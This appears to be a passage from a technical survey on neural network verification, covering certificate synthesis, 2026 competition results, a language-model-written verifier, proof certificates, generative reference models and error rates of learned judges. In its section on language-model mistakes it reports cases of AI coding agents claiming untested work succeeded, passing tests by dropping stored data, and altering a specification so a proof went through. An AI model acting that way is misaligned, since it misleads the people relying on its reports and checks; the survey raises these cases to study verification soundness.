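The network trains on a finite sample of states, with a loss that penalises every violation of the conditions. When the loss is low enough, the verifier checks the whole region. It either proves the conditions or returns a counterexample, which is added to the sample for another round of training. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive but notes that it works on many different problems. The loop may run forever, since correcting V in one place can break it in another, and a small network may be unable to represent any valid certificate.

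*Fossil 2.0* (2023) describes a tool that runs this loop with SMT solvers as the verifier and can train the controller together with its certificate. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) applies the loop to a learned model of the system.

Some methods leave out the exact check. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) describes how to train a certificate from a finite number of recorded trajectories, without equations for the system. The guarantee is then probabilistic, like those from random tests.

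### What verifiers can check in 2026

A certificate has to hold over the entire state space, whereas most robustness questions concern a small box around one image. The larger region makes the initial bounds loose, so the verifier has to split it into smaller boxes. Dividing the range of each state variable into 20 parts gives 400 boxes for two variables, 64 million for six and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve.

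The cersyve benchmark comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) and covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate defines a set of states, and the verifier must prove that every state in the set satisfies the task's safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set. Yang, Hu and colleagues used a verifier's counterexamples in training, then used integer programming to prove certificates for all nine tasks.

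The 2026 competition used 12 networks from this benchmark, each with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Some had not yet gone through the final stage of training, so failures were to be expected.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, vibecheck | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| SuperSimple, SobolBox, n2v | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |

SuperSimple, which never splits, found all six counterexamples but produced no proofs. Faulty certificates of this size are easy to detect, but the proofs require a complete verifier.

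The drone benchmark, where α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, tests whether a controller stabilises a drone moving in a vertical plane, a system with six state variables. Each question covers a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The ring excludes the target state, near which the decrease in V shrinks to zero and becomes hard to prove. A small trained network represents the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that network and not directly to a drone.

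Engineers without a certificate can still track the control loop for a limited time. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 systems with neural controllers. These tools compute a set that contains every state the system can reach at each moment. In one problem, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tools must show that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds. In another, a car must reach a target within ten seconds from a starting area 0.05 units wide in each direction. This approach needs no guess, but the result covers only the chosen starting states and time span.

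### Useless certificates and verifier errors

The two cersyve conditions hold even for an empty set, because it contains no unsafe state and no state from which the system could leave it. A network that marks every state as outside the set would therefore pass every check, but its certificate would be worthless. Training has to reward large sets as well as valid ones, and engineers should ask how much of the state space a certificate covers. Barrier functions avoid this problem if their conditions require the set to contain the initial states.

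The training loop also makes verifier errors more dangerous, because it stops at the first candidate the verifier accepts, even if that candidate is invalid. If a verifier wrongly accepts one invalid certificate in a thousand, independently each time, and the loop submits a hundred invalid candidates, the chance that it stops at one of them is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for a single check. Real errors are not independent, and training could drift towards networks that trigger a particular bug or rounding problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the final certificate with a second verifier that was not used in training, or by requiring a proof that a separate checker accepts.

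## Verifiers written by language models

In the previous section's methods, exact code checks whatever the learned model proposes. A language model can also write that code, but then its mistakes can lead to wrong "holds" answers.

### vibecheck

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built the verifier vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded". In vibe coding, as *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes it, a developer explains in ordinary language what a program should do, a language model writes the code, and the developer accepts it with little or no review. The developer judges the code by running it and asks the model for changes.

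Bak knew what to ask for, though. Stony Brook University's staff profile *Stanley Bak* lists neural network verification as a research interest, and Bak wrote an earlier verifier, nnenum, and helps to organise VNN-COMP. So vibecheck shows what the model can build under a specialist's direction, and a newcomer to the field might not get the same result.

According to Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and slopes optimised as in α-CROWN. It also uses star sets, which are zonotopes with additional linear inequalities on their unknowns. Its branch-and-bound solver, which Bak and Wehbe describe as "maybe new", does the splitting on a GPU. The other techniques come from the published literature.

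In the regular track of the 2026 competition, vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. It had or tied for the best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. The table covers some of the benchmarks where the two tools differed and shows how many questions each tool settled.

| Benchmark | Questions | vibecheck | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 22 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 111 | 123 |
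| Database and streaming software | 194 | 184 | 194 |
| Certifiably trained classifiers | 60 | 33 | 38 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 53 | 59 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 178 | 177 |

vibecheck fell about 121 points short of the possible 2,400, losing 44.5 of them on vision transformers and 38.9 on traffic signs. The loss on vision transformers is so large mainly because ACT's 200 unrefuted "holds" answers set the top score there. On SoundnessBench it came first despite settling fewer questions, because α,β-CROWN lost 150 points for an error. nnenum came 11th, although it ran only on CPUs and entered about half the benchmarks. A language model can clearly write a competitive verifier, and quickly.

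### How well the competition tests soundness

vibecheck does not appear in the competition's table of incorrect results. For its 1,161 "violated" answers, this is strong evidence, because the organisers ran the network on each counterexample. Its 1,947 "holds" answers came with no such evidence, and the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance.

Agreement between tools offers some reassurance. On 13 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled every question, so apart from borderline cases it must have agreed with all 1,286 of vibecheck's "holds" answers there. But the two tools could share a mistake, because they use similar methods and the language model may have learned from α,β-CROWN's public code.

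The organisers can catch a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample that vibecheck missed. The published totals imply at least 22 such questions (14 on traffic signs, six on SoundnessBench and two on malware detection), and vibecheck did not answer "holds" to any of them. If these 22 were a random sample of the false properties that vibecheck fails to refute, the 3/n rule would put its rate of wrong "holds" answers on such properties at no more than about 14%. But the sample is not random, because it includes only questions where another tool found a counterexample, and a bug may do the most harm where counterexamples are hardest to find.

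The scoring also lets tools gain points by guessing. An unrefuted "holds" earns 10 points and a refuted one loses 150, so guessing "holds" raises the expected score whenever the chance of refutation is below one in sixteen. On four benchmarks, no tool found a valid counterexample, and vibecheck left 109 questions undecided there. Had it answered "holds" to all of them, it would have won the competition with 2,342.4 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,335.7. α,β-CROWN's total would have dropped to that figure because scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark. vibecheck evidently does not guess whenever doing so would raise its expected score.

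Two tools can contradict each other without either losing points. On a cruise control benchmark in the extended track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and refuted the other 16, while vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. For at least one property, then, α,β-CROWN reported "holds" and vibecheck reported "violated". The tolerance for borderline counterexamples allows this, and the scores do not show which tool was right.

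### Are human-written verifiers any better?

The leading human-written verifiers have no proof of correctness either, and several gave wrong or unsupported answers in the same competition. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* notes that standards for safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft, require traceable evidence of correct behaviour, which vibe-coded programs lack. Human-written research verifiers seldom have such evidence either.

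Still, researchers have had years to use the older tools and look for their bugs. Troxell and colleagues ran their suite of problems with known answers on five verifiers, but not on vibecheck. Running it on vibecheck too would be an easy way to learn more.

Language models also make some mistakes that reviewers may not expect. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, recounts asking Opus 4.8, which wrote most of vibecheck, to build and validate a tool. The tool failed on simple cases, and by the model's own account afterwards, it had documented the tool as working without ever running the demonstration. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. A model working towards a competition score could make a similar change to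 a verifier, such as skipping a slow case that no test covers. There is no sign that this happened with vibecheck, but a model's own report that it has tested its code is weak evidence.

### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

Claude also helped produce a far more surprising result, whose acceptance rests on a machine check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take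 more than six months. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version.

No one had to trust Claude to accept the proof. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. People still have to trust the kernel, make sure that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and check for steps that the proof assumes without proving. Lean marks these steps with the word "sorry", as the newsletter The AI Architect explains in an article about ten other proofs, released by OpenAI. Lean does not check whether an argument is original. Those ten proofs contained no "sorry", but two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in them.

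A verifier's "holds" answer is also a mathematical statement, but vibecheck gives only the conclusion. Bak and Wehbe describe vibecheck in the competition report without mentioning certificates or a proof that its code is correct. Either would let users rely on "holds" answers without trusting the language model that wrote it.

### Certificates for each answer

alabsystems' *ny*, a neural network verifier written in the programming language Rust, produces certificates for some of its answers. Andrew Yates created it, and its documentation does not mention whether a language model wrote any of the code. For an answer with a valid certificate, the author makes no difference.

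One of its examples is a network that computes |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. The property is that the output stays below 2. The upper lines for the two ReLUs give

|x| ≤ (x/2 + ½) + (−x/2 + ½) = 1,

which is enough. ny recomputes a bound of this kind in exact fractions and records the multipliers that prove it, in the style of the Farkas certificates described earlier. A separate program called Clean can then check the certificate without using any of ny's solver code. Clean comes from the same developer, so an independently written checker would be still better evidence.

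These certificates cover only fully connected ReLU networks with at most 8,192 hidden units, which excludes the convolutional image classifiers in the competition. ny also switches them off in its competition mode to settle more questions. On the SAT ReLU benchmark, ny instead passes the problem to a solver for logical formulas. A proof checker written in Lean has confirmed the solver's refutations for all 50 true properties.

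ny's results on cersyve, the benchmark of control certificates, are only partly checked. For five of the nine control systems, a proof kernel has confirmed that if every single step is safe, the system stays safe forever. ny itself supplies the answers about single steps, so its code apparently remains in the trusted base.

vibecheck would need more kinds of certificate than ny offers, including one for integer programming. In return, certificates would let Bak and Wehbe keep changing the code. A new version might introduce a bug, but the checker would still reject any invalid proof.

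### Proofs about the verifier's code

The alternative is to prove once that the program never outputs "holds" for a property that is false. Users would then not need a certificate for each answer, but the developers would have to update the proof whenever they changed the code.

Language models can already write such proofs for other software. The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 wrote a program for intersecting polygons, with a proof that Lean accepted, on its first attempt, a task at which earlier models had failed. This is one case with a very short specification. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. However, security properties usually require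 much less than full correctness, so a program that stays within its own memory can still compute the wrong bound.

For verifiers, it may be easiest to start with individual rules. Vojdani describes SAIL, a 2026 system in which a language model proposes rules for analysing ordinary programs. SAIL accepts a rule only if an SMT solver proves

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every abstract input a.

For example, a could be a pair of limits, and γ(a) the set of numbers between them. The function f is the actual operation, and f♯ is the proposed rule for computing new limits. The condition requires the new limits to include every result that f can produce from numbers in γ(a).

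Suppose a model proposed that a ReLU turns the limits [l, u] into [0, u]. This is exact for [−2, 2] and loose for [1, 2]. But for [−2, −1] it gives [0, −1], an interval that contains no numbers, although the real output is 0. A verifier could then "prove" any property, because an empty interval contains no output that violates it. Tests without an inactive neuron would miss the bug. The SMT solver would find the failing interval, and the model could correct its rule to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

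The same approach can expose mistakes in human-written tools. Vojdani found at least one soundness bug in an existing program analyser by asking a language model to prove that the analysis was sound.

Proofs about neural network verifiers have so far covered only parts of them. Desmartin and colleagues proved a theorem about a checker for Marabou's certificates, not about Marabou itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) deals with one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. ny has Lean proofs of the mathematical facts behind its certificates, but its proofs about relaxations concern a copy of the code. The developers are still working to connect that copy to the code ny runs.

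Random testing can help close such a gap. Vojdani gives the example of Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. Its developers proved properties of a simple model of Cedar, then compared the model with the fast production code on millions of generated inputs. They found four bugs in one component through the proofs and another 21 through testing. The developers of a verifier could likewise compare a slow, proved reference version with the fast version on many small networks. This would not prove the fast version correct, but a disagreement would point to a specific bug.

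A proof of vibecheck's own code would also leave out Gurobi, the closed-source commercial optimiser it uses, and the software that runs on the GPU. Certificates avoid this problem. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company SF-Tensor is describing PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language, in Lean so that engineers can prove GPU programs correct.

### Who writes the statement to be proved

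Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that language models do much of the proving, the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling the software. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified, and that such systems can still have bugs.

A neural network verifier is sound if, whenever it answers "holds", every input in X gives an output in Y. A formal version of this statement must also define what each of the network's operations computes and whether the results are exact or rounded. A language model that is allowed to edit the statement can make the proof easier by changing what it proves. In one experiment that Vojdani describes, a user mistyped the definition of a number sequence, which left one value undefined. The language model invented the missing value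 instead of pointing out the typo, and the proof then succeeded, but for a different sequence from the one the user wanted. The researchers' system caught the change by translating the formal definition back into plain language.

People can write a verifier's soundness statement once and keep the model from altering it. A soundness proof would not show that the verifier is useful, but the competition already measures how many questions a verifier can settle.

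## Using one learned model to define what is safe for another

To prove that a car brakes for pedestrians, engineers need a set X of the photographs that show a pedestrian. No formula over pixel values identifies those photographs, just as no formula over letters identifies harmful sentences. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in operation, but that in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. Engineers usually substitute a small region around each training example, as in local robustness, but most of the images a camera will record lie outside those regions.

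When no formula defines what is safe, a trained reference model can take its place. It can generate the inputs, measure the output or predict how a machine will move. The verifier treats the reference model and the network under test as one larger network. The proof then applies to a pedestrian or a runway as the reference model represents it, and the verifier does not check whether that representation is accurate.

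### Two networks that must agree

Sometimes the reference model is an earlier version of the same network. Engineers often round a network's weights to save memory, or retrain it, and then want to know whether the new network g still behaves like the original f. For a tolerance ε, the property is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in X.

For classifiers, engineers can instead require that both networks choose the same class.

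In the running example, the original network is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose a coarser number format turns the weights on x₂ from ±1 into ±0.9, so that

g = ReLU(x₁ + 0.9x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.9x₂).

The outputs of both networks range from 0 to 2. If the verifier analyses each network separately, even these exact ranges only show that the outputs differ by at most 2. Comparing matching units gives a much tighter bound. The inputs to each matching pair of ReLUs differ by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so each pair contributes at most 0.1 and |f − g| ≤ 0.2. The true maximum difference is 0.1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = ±1.

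A verifier can use this shortcut only if its input specifies which units match. Engineers can provide this information in VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new specification language. A query declares the networks and then lists the conditions for a counterexample. Here, the conditions are that both networks receive the same input and that either f(x) − g(x) or g(x) − f(x) exceeds ε. The declaration of g can include the label "isomorphic-to f", which means that the networks have the same structure but different weights. The label "equal-to" marks two runs of a single network file, as in global robustness. For a small network trained to imitate a large one, two declarations without these labels are enough.

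VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so engineers had to merge two networks into one file first. Roy and colleagues object that merging keeps solvers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one that will run in practice. Version 2.0 lets isomorphic networks use different number types but does not convert between those types. This still limits its use for compressed networks, because a condition cannot directly compare a 32-bit floating-point output with an 8-bit integer one.

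The extended track of the 2026 competition included the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, which exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four. PyRAT proved 40, vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. Ladner and colleagues report these scores but do not describe the properties, which are in the benchmark's public files.

An equivalence proof carries properties over from f to g, with a loss of ε. In the example, f never exceeds 2, so g never exceeds 2.2 and also satisfies y ≤ 2.5. If f and g are classifiers and each class's score differs by at most ε between them, g chooses the same class as f wherever f's winning class leads by more than 2ε. Mistakes also carry over, so if f advises an aircraft to turn the wrong way, an equivalent g will usually do the same, even though the proof of equivalence is correct.

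### Images from a generator

When the reference model supplies the inputs, the property becomes

N(G(s, z)) lies in Y for all s in S and all z in Z.

G is the generator, and s describes the situation, such as an aircraft's position. The latent variables z are a few numbers that account for everything else that varies in the picture.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using pictures from a camera on the wing. (Guy Katz, of Reluplex, is a different person.) The state s consists of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The network estimates both from the picture, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

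The generator was trained on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, as part of a conditional generative adversarial network. The generator produces a picture for a given state, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from those in the training data. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator misclassifies as training data. Joining the generator to the steering network gave a network with only four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables), while the steering network alone has 128, one for each pixel.

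The researchers divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every picture that the generator can produce there. They then combined these bounds with the aircraft's equations of motion,

p ← p + vΔt sin θ  
θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where the speed v is 5 metres per second, L is the 5 metres between front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. The result was a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small area around the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no time to turn.

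Such questions are now easy to answer for a network with four inputs. The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark uses the same joined network and tests, for 60 regions, whether the output stays close to a given linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, and the property holds in 59 of them.

Some of this ease comes from simplification. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, note that the researchers reduced the pictures from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale. The generator in the proof is a smaller network trained to imitate a better one. Sydney Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, because pictures near the ends of the range had visible flaws.

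The proof does not show whether real pictures resemble the generated ones. The paper measures this by the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture that the generator can produce for the same state. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. One candidate generator did badly because it seemed to produce only views from between the painted dashes of the centre line. A proof using that generator would have left out the dashes, and the verifier's output would not have revealed the omission.

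The researchers chose a better generator, but their measure has two weaknesses. They applied it to the generator's own training pictures, on which the generator should do best. The proof also covers only the generator's exact outputs, which the training pictures closely resemble but don't match. All the pictures show one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work.

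The distribution-shift benchmark, which uses slanted digits, has the same structure but adds a third trained network. This network estimates the typical slant for each digit, and the property covers a ball of latent values around that estimate. The 64 proofs therefore rely on two trained models to define what counts as a slanted digit.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

The latent variables of the taxiing generator have no defined meaning, so nobody can say which conditions the range ±0.8 covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained generators whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so Z is a stated range of conditions. Their main test is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed.

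The colour generator has about 29,000 parameters. On pictures not used in training, it scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier generator with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489.

The table shows the results for 10,000 cells of starting states. A cell counts as failing if the car enters an unsafe state from at least one point in it.

| Pictures from | Method | Proved safe | Failing | Undecided | GPU-hours |
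|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale adversarial network | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale adversarial network | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour generator with physical variables | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the undecided colour cells had yet to be analysed. The colour experiment also replaced the benchmark's attention-based vision network with a convolutional one, because attention is still hard to bound.

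In this model, the latent variables can take new values for every picture, 20 times a second. The proofs therefore cover constant lighting and every kind of flicker, which makes them stronger than necessary. Failures are harder to interpret, because some may depend on flicker that no real road has. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces. So far they have compared it only with simulated pictures.

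### A network as a measuring instrument

A reference model can also decide when a requirement applies. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose specification networks, which are highly specialised networks that stand in for concepts without a formula. With a specification network S that detects pedestrians, the braking property could be

if S(x) = "pedestrian", then N(x) = "brake", for all x in X.

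The verifier runs S and N side by side on the same picture, so this is an ordinary property of one larger network. Xie, Kersting and Neider also define a logical language, NeSAL, for writing such conditions. What the property requires depends on S, whatever the picture really shows:

| Picture | Output of S | Requirement on N |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | "pedestrian" | brake |
| A pedestrian | anything else | none |
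| An empty road | "pedestrian" | brake |
| An empty road | anything else | none |

The second row is the dangerous one, because N may drive on whenever S misses a pedestrian. A proof guarantees only that N misses pedestrians no more often than S does. If S and N learned from the same photographs, they may well miss the same people, and the proof will still succeed. The third row is a problem if X contains every possible arrangement of pixels, because S will probably label some patterns of noise as pedestrians, and the verifier may return these as counterexamples.

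An engineer with a nearly perfect detector could connect it directly to the brakes, so a specification network is most useful when it is more accurate than N but too slow to run in the car. Such a network is likely to be large, which makes the proof harder. A vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a written phrase, could serve as S for almost any concept, but these models have many millions of parameters and usually rely on attention. In the 2026 competition, the best tools left many verification questions unresolved for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

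The competition's cGAN benchmark uses a learned instrument to measure a generator. The generator draws the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance d, and four latent variables control the surroundings. The discriminator then reads a distance from the picture. For d within r of some value d₀, and latent variables in a small box, the property is

|D(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ r′,

where D is the distance reading and r′ is slightly larger than r. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

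A proof here shows only that the two networks agree, so the picture may still be wrong. If the generator draws the vehicle at 22 metres when asked for 20, and the discriminator reads 22 metres as 20, the errors cancel and the property holds. This could realistically happen because the two networks were trained together and the generator learned to satisfy the discriminator. A counterexample is also ambiguous, because either network could be at fault.

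### A learned model of the machine

The taxiing proof used a trained model for the pictures and equations for the motion. In LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark from the section on learned proposals, a small trained network replaces the equations of motion. The α,β-CROWN team designed it this way so that the verifier would handle only ReLUs and no trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted 12. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any properties, and no other tool settled any.

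Let f̂ be the trained motion model and f the drone's real motion. If engineers know how far apart the two can be, they can often extend a proof about f̂ to f. The two-variable system from that section shows how. There, V(x) = |x₁| + 4|x₂| and V(f̂(x)) ≤ ¾V(x). Suppose that f and f̂ never differ by more than 0.01 in either variable. This changes V by at most 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05, so

V(f(x)) ≤ ¾V(x) + 0.05.

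The right-hand side is smaller than V(x) whenever V(x) > 0.2. If V(x) is at most 0.2, the next value is at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The real system therefore approaches the region V ≤ 0.2 and, once inside, cannot leave it. The proof no longer shows that the system reaches the target exactly, but this may be good enough for a drone holding its position.

The argument depends on the 0.01 limit. For a drone with known equations, engineers could try to prove such a limit over the whole region, which would give a complete proof about those equations. If they only measure the difference on recorded flights, the limit might fail in conditions that weren't recorded. Camera images have no underlying equations to compare with, so engineers can only measure the difference.

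### The embedding gap

Text adds another difficulty, because networks work on numbers and requirements concern meanings. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They split the proof for a program with a neural component into three parts, which for a chatbot's input filter would be:

1. The network gives the right answer for every list of numbers in some set.
2. If so, the filter gives the right answer for every sentence that the requirement is about.
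3. If the filter does that, the whole chatbot behaves as required.

Neural network verifiers prove only the first part.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how wide the gap can be. One of its two networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other recognises requests for medical advice. For each sentence, the designers produced variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. A second language model, Sentence-BERT, turned every variant into a vector, and the network receives 30 numbers per sentence. X is the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the variants, and the property is that the network recognises every point in the box.

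In an invented example with two numbers per sentence, three variants have the vectors (0.1, 0.4), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2), so the box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. A user's own phrasing might have the vector (0.35, 0.3), which the proof does not cover because it is outside the box. The proof does cover the corner (0.3, 0.4), although perhaps no sentence has that vector, or only one with a different meaning.

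New phrasings should fall outside the box quite often. Suppose the designers have k variants, and a new one comes from the same source. In any one dimension, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 values, so it has a 2/(k + 1) chance of being the lowest or the highest. With 19 variants this chance is 10%, and the new phrasing falls outside the box in three of the 30 dimensions on average. The chance that it falls outside in at least one dimension is at most the sum for all 30, which is 60/(k + 1), so 1,199 variants would be enough to keep that chance below about 5%. Real users also phrase things differently from Vicuna, which could make the risk higher.

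Tools found counterexamples to 662 of the benchmark's properties, but these are also vectors, and nobody has shown that they correspond to sentences someone could type. A property can therefore be false only for vectors that no sentence produces, which would be harmless in practice. Proving a property also doesn't guarantee that it covers what users write.

Cordeiro and colleagues give a milder case, in which a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, or the reverse. The verifier usually receives the whole interval from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. A proof for the interval covers both valid values, and the only drawback is an occasional false alarm. For cases like this, engineers can describe the encoding in a specification language called Vehicle, which translates requirements about the original objects into queries about numbers. Vehicle cannot do this for "all sentences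 with this meaning" unless someone first defines that set.

### Combining a proof with a sample

Engineers can estimate how much of reality a reference model leaves out. Suppose they take 1,000 new pictures from the real camera and find that the generator can produce every one of them. By the 3/n rule, they can state with 95% confidence that it cannot produce at most about 0.3% of the pictures that the camera will take. If a verifier has proved that the network is right on everything the generator can produce, then

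P(network is wrong) ≤ P(generator cannot produce the picture) ≤ 0.3%.

The exact proof is now part of a statistical guarantee, which a few misses would weaken but not invalidate. If five of the 1,000 pictures were out of range, the limit would be about 1.05%.

A generator almost never reproduces a photograph exactly, so the engineers must choose a tolerance r and count a photograph as covered if it lies within r of a generated picture. The verifier must then prove the property for every picture within r of any picture the generator can produce. For the taxiing network, this adds a small unknown to each of the 128 pixels, which removes much of the advantage of having only four inputs. A larger r covers more photographs but makes the proof harder. The engineers must choose r before they look at the sample.

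The pictures must be independent draws from the conditions in which the network will operate, and they must not have been used to train or adjust the generator. The training pictures in the taxiing study don't qualify, and new pictures from the simulator would support a claim only about the simulator. The engineers also need to know the true state for each picture, because a view from 3 metres left of the centre line is not covered if the generator produces it only for 5 metres. It is easier to check whether the generator can produce a given picture. The engineers search for latent variables that produce it, and anyone can confirm a successful search by running the generator. If the search fails, they count the picture as uncovered.

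If the engineers tested the network directly on the same 1,000 pictures and it made no mistakes, they would get the same limit of 0.3% without a verifier. The proof becomes valuable when the network or the mix of views changes. After retraining the steering network, the engineers can keep the sample and repeat only the proof, because whether a picture is in range does not depend on that network. If rare views become common, the network is still right on all of those that the generator covers, while the result of a direct test no longer applies.

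The 0.3% limit applies to each picture, and a controller uses many. At one picture per second, the chance that 16 seconds of taxiing includes an uncovered picture could be as high as 16 × 0.3% = 4.8%. A car that takes 20 pictures a second uses 100 in a five-second stop, which raises the limit to 100 × 0.3% = 30%. The engineers can avoid this by sampling entire runs and counting a run as covered only if every picture in it is covered. If 1,000 independent runs are all covered, they can state with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of runs contain an uncovered picture.

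## Learned judges and the guarantees they can give

Nobody can write down sets X and Y for "this program does what the customer asked" or "this answer is harmless", so developers often let a language model judge whether such properties hold. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes an item and some context and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to supply rewards for reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data. How useful the verdicts are depends on how often the judge is wrong, and on which items.

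### False-accept rates

A judge's false-accept rate is the share of unsafe items it accepts, and its false-reject rate is the share of safe items it rejects. A false accept corresponds to a verifier wrongly reporting that a property holds. Developers can only estimate the false-accept rate from samples. If the judge rejects every item in a random sample of 3,000 unsafe items, the 3/n rule puts its false-accept rate at no more than 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

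All 3,000 items must be known to be unsafe. If 1% of a system's outputs are unsafe, reviewers must read about 300,000 outputs to find 3,000 such items.

The 0.1% is an average over the distribution the sample came from, so it guarantees nothing about any particular item. Many judges can be set up to give the same verdict whenever they see the same item. Such a judge is either right or wrong about each item, and a rate of 0.1% means that one unsafe item in a thousand gets through every time the judge sees it.

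Small error rates add up over many attempts, as in the training loop for control certificates. If the judge accepts exactly 0.1% of unsafe candidates, and n unsafe candidates are drawn independently from the tested distribution, the chance that it rejects all of them is 0.999ⁿ.

| Unsafe candidates | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
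| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

To keep the chance of accepting any of 1,000 unsafe candidates below 5%, the judge's false-acceptance rate would have to be about 0.005%. Showing this takes roughly 58,000 unsafe samples with no errors. The candidates may also not resemble those samples at all, because training or selecting a system to satisfy a judge tends to favour outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

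Known error rates are more useful for correcting averages. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and it accepts 78% of a model's answers. If b is the true share of good answers, then 0.95b + 0.10(1 − b) = 0.78, so b is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimates, and notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as true or correct them with rules of thumb. The correction estimates the share of good answers but does not show which answers are good. It also assumes the judge's error rates are the same for this model as for the models used to measure them.

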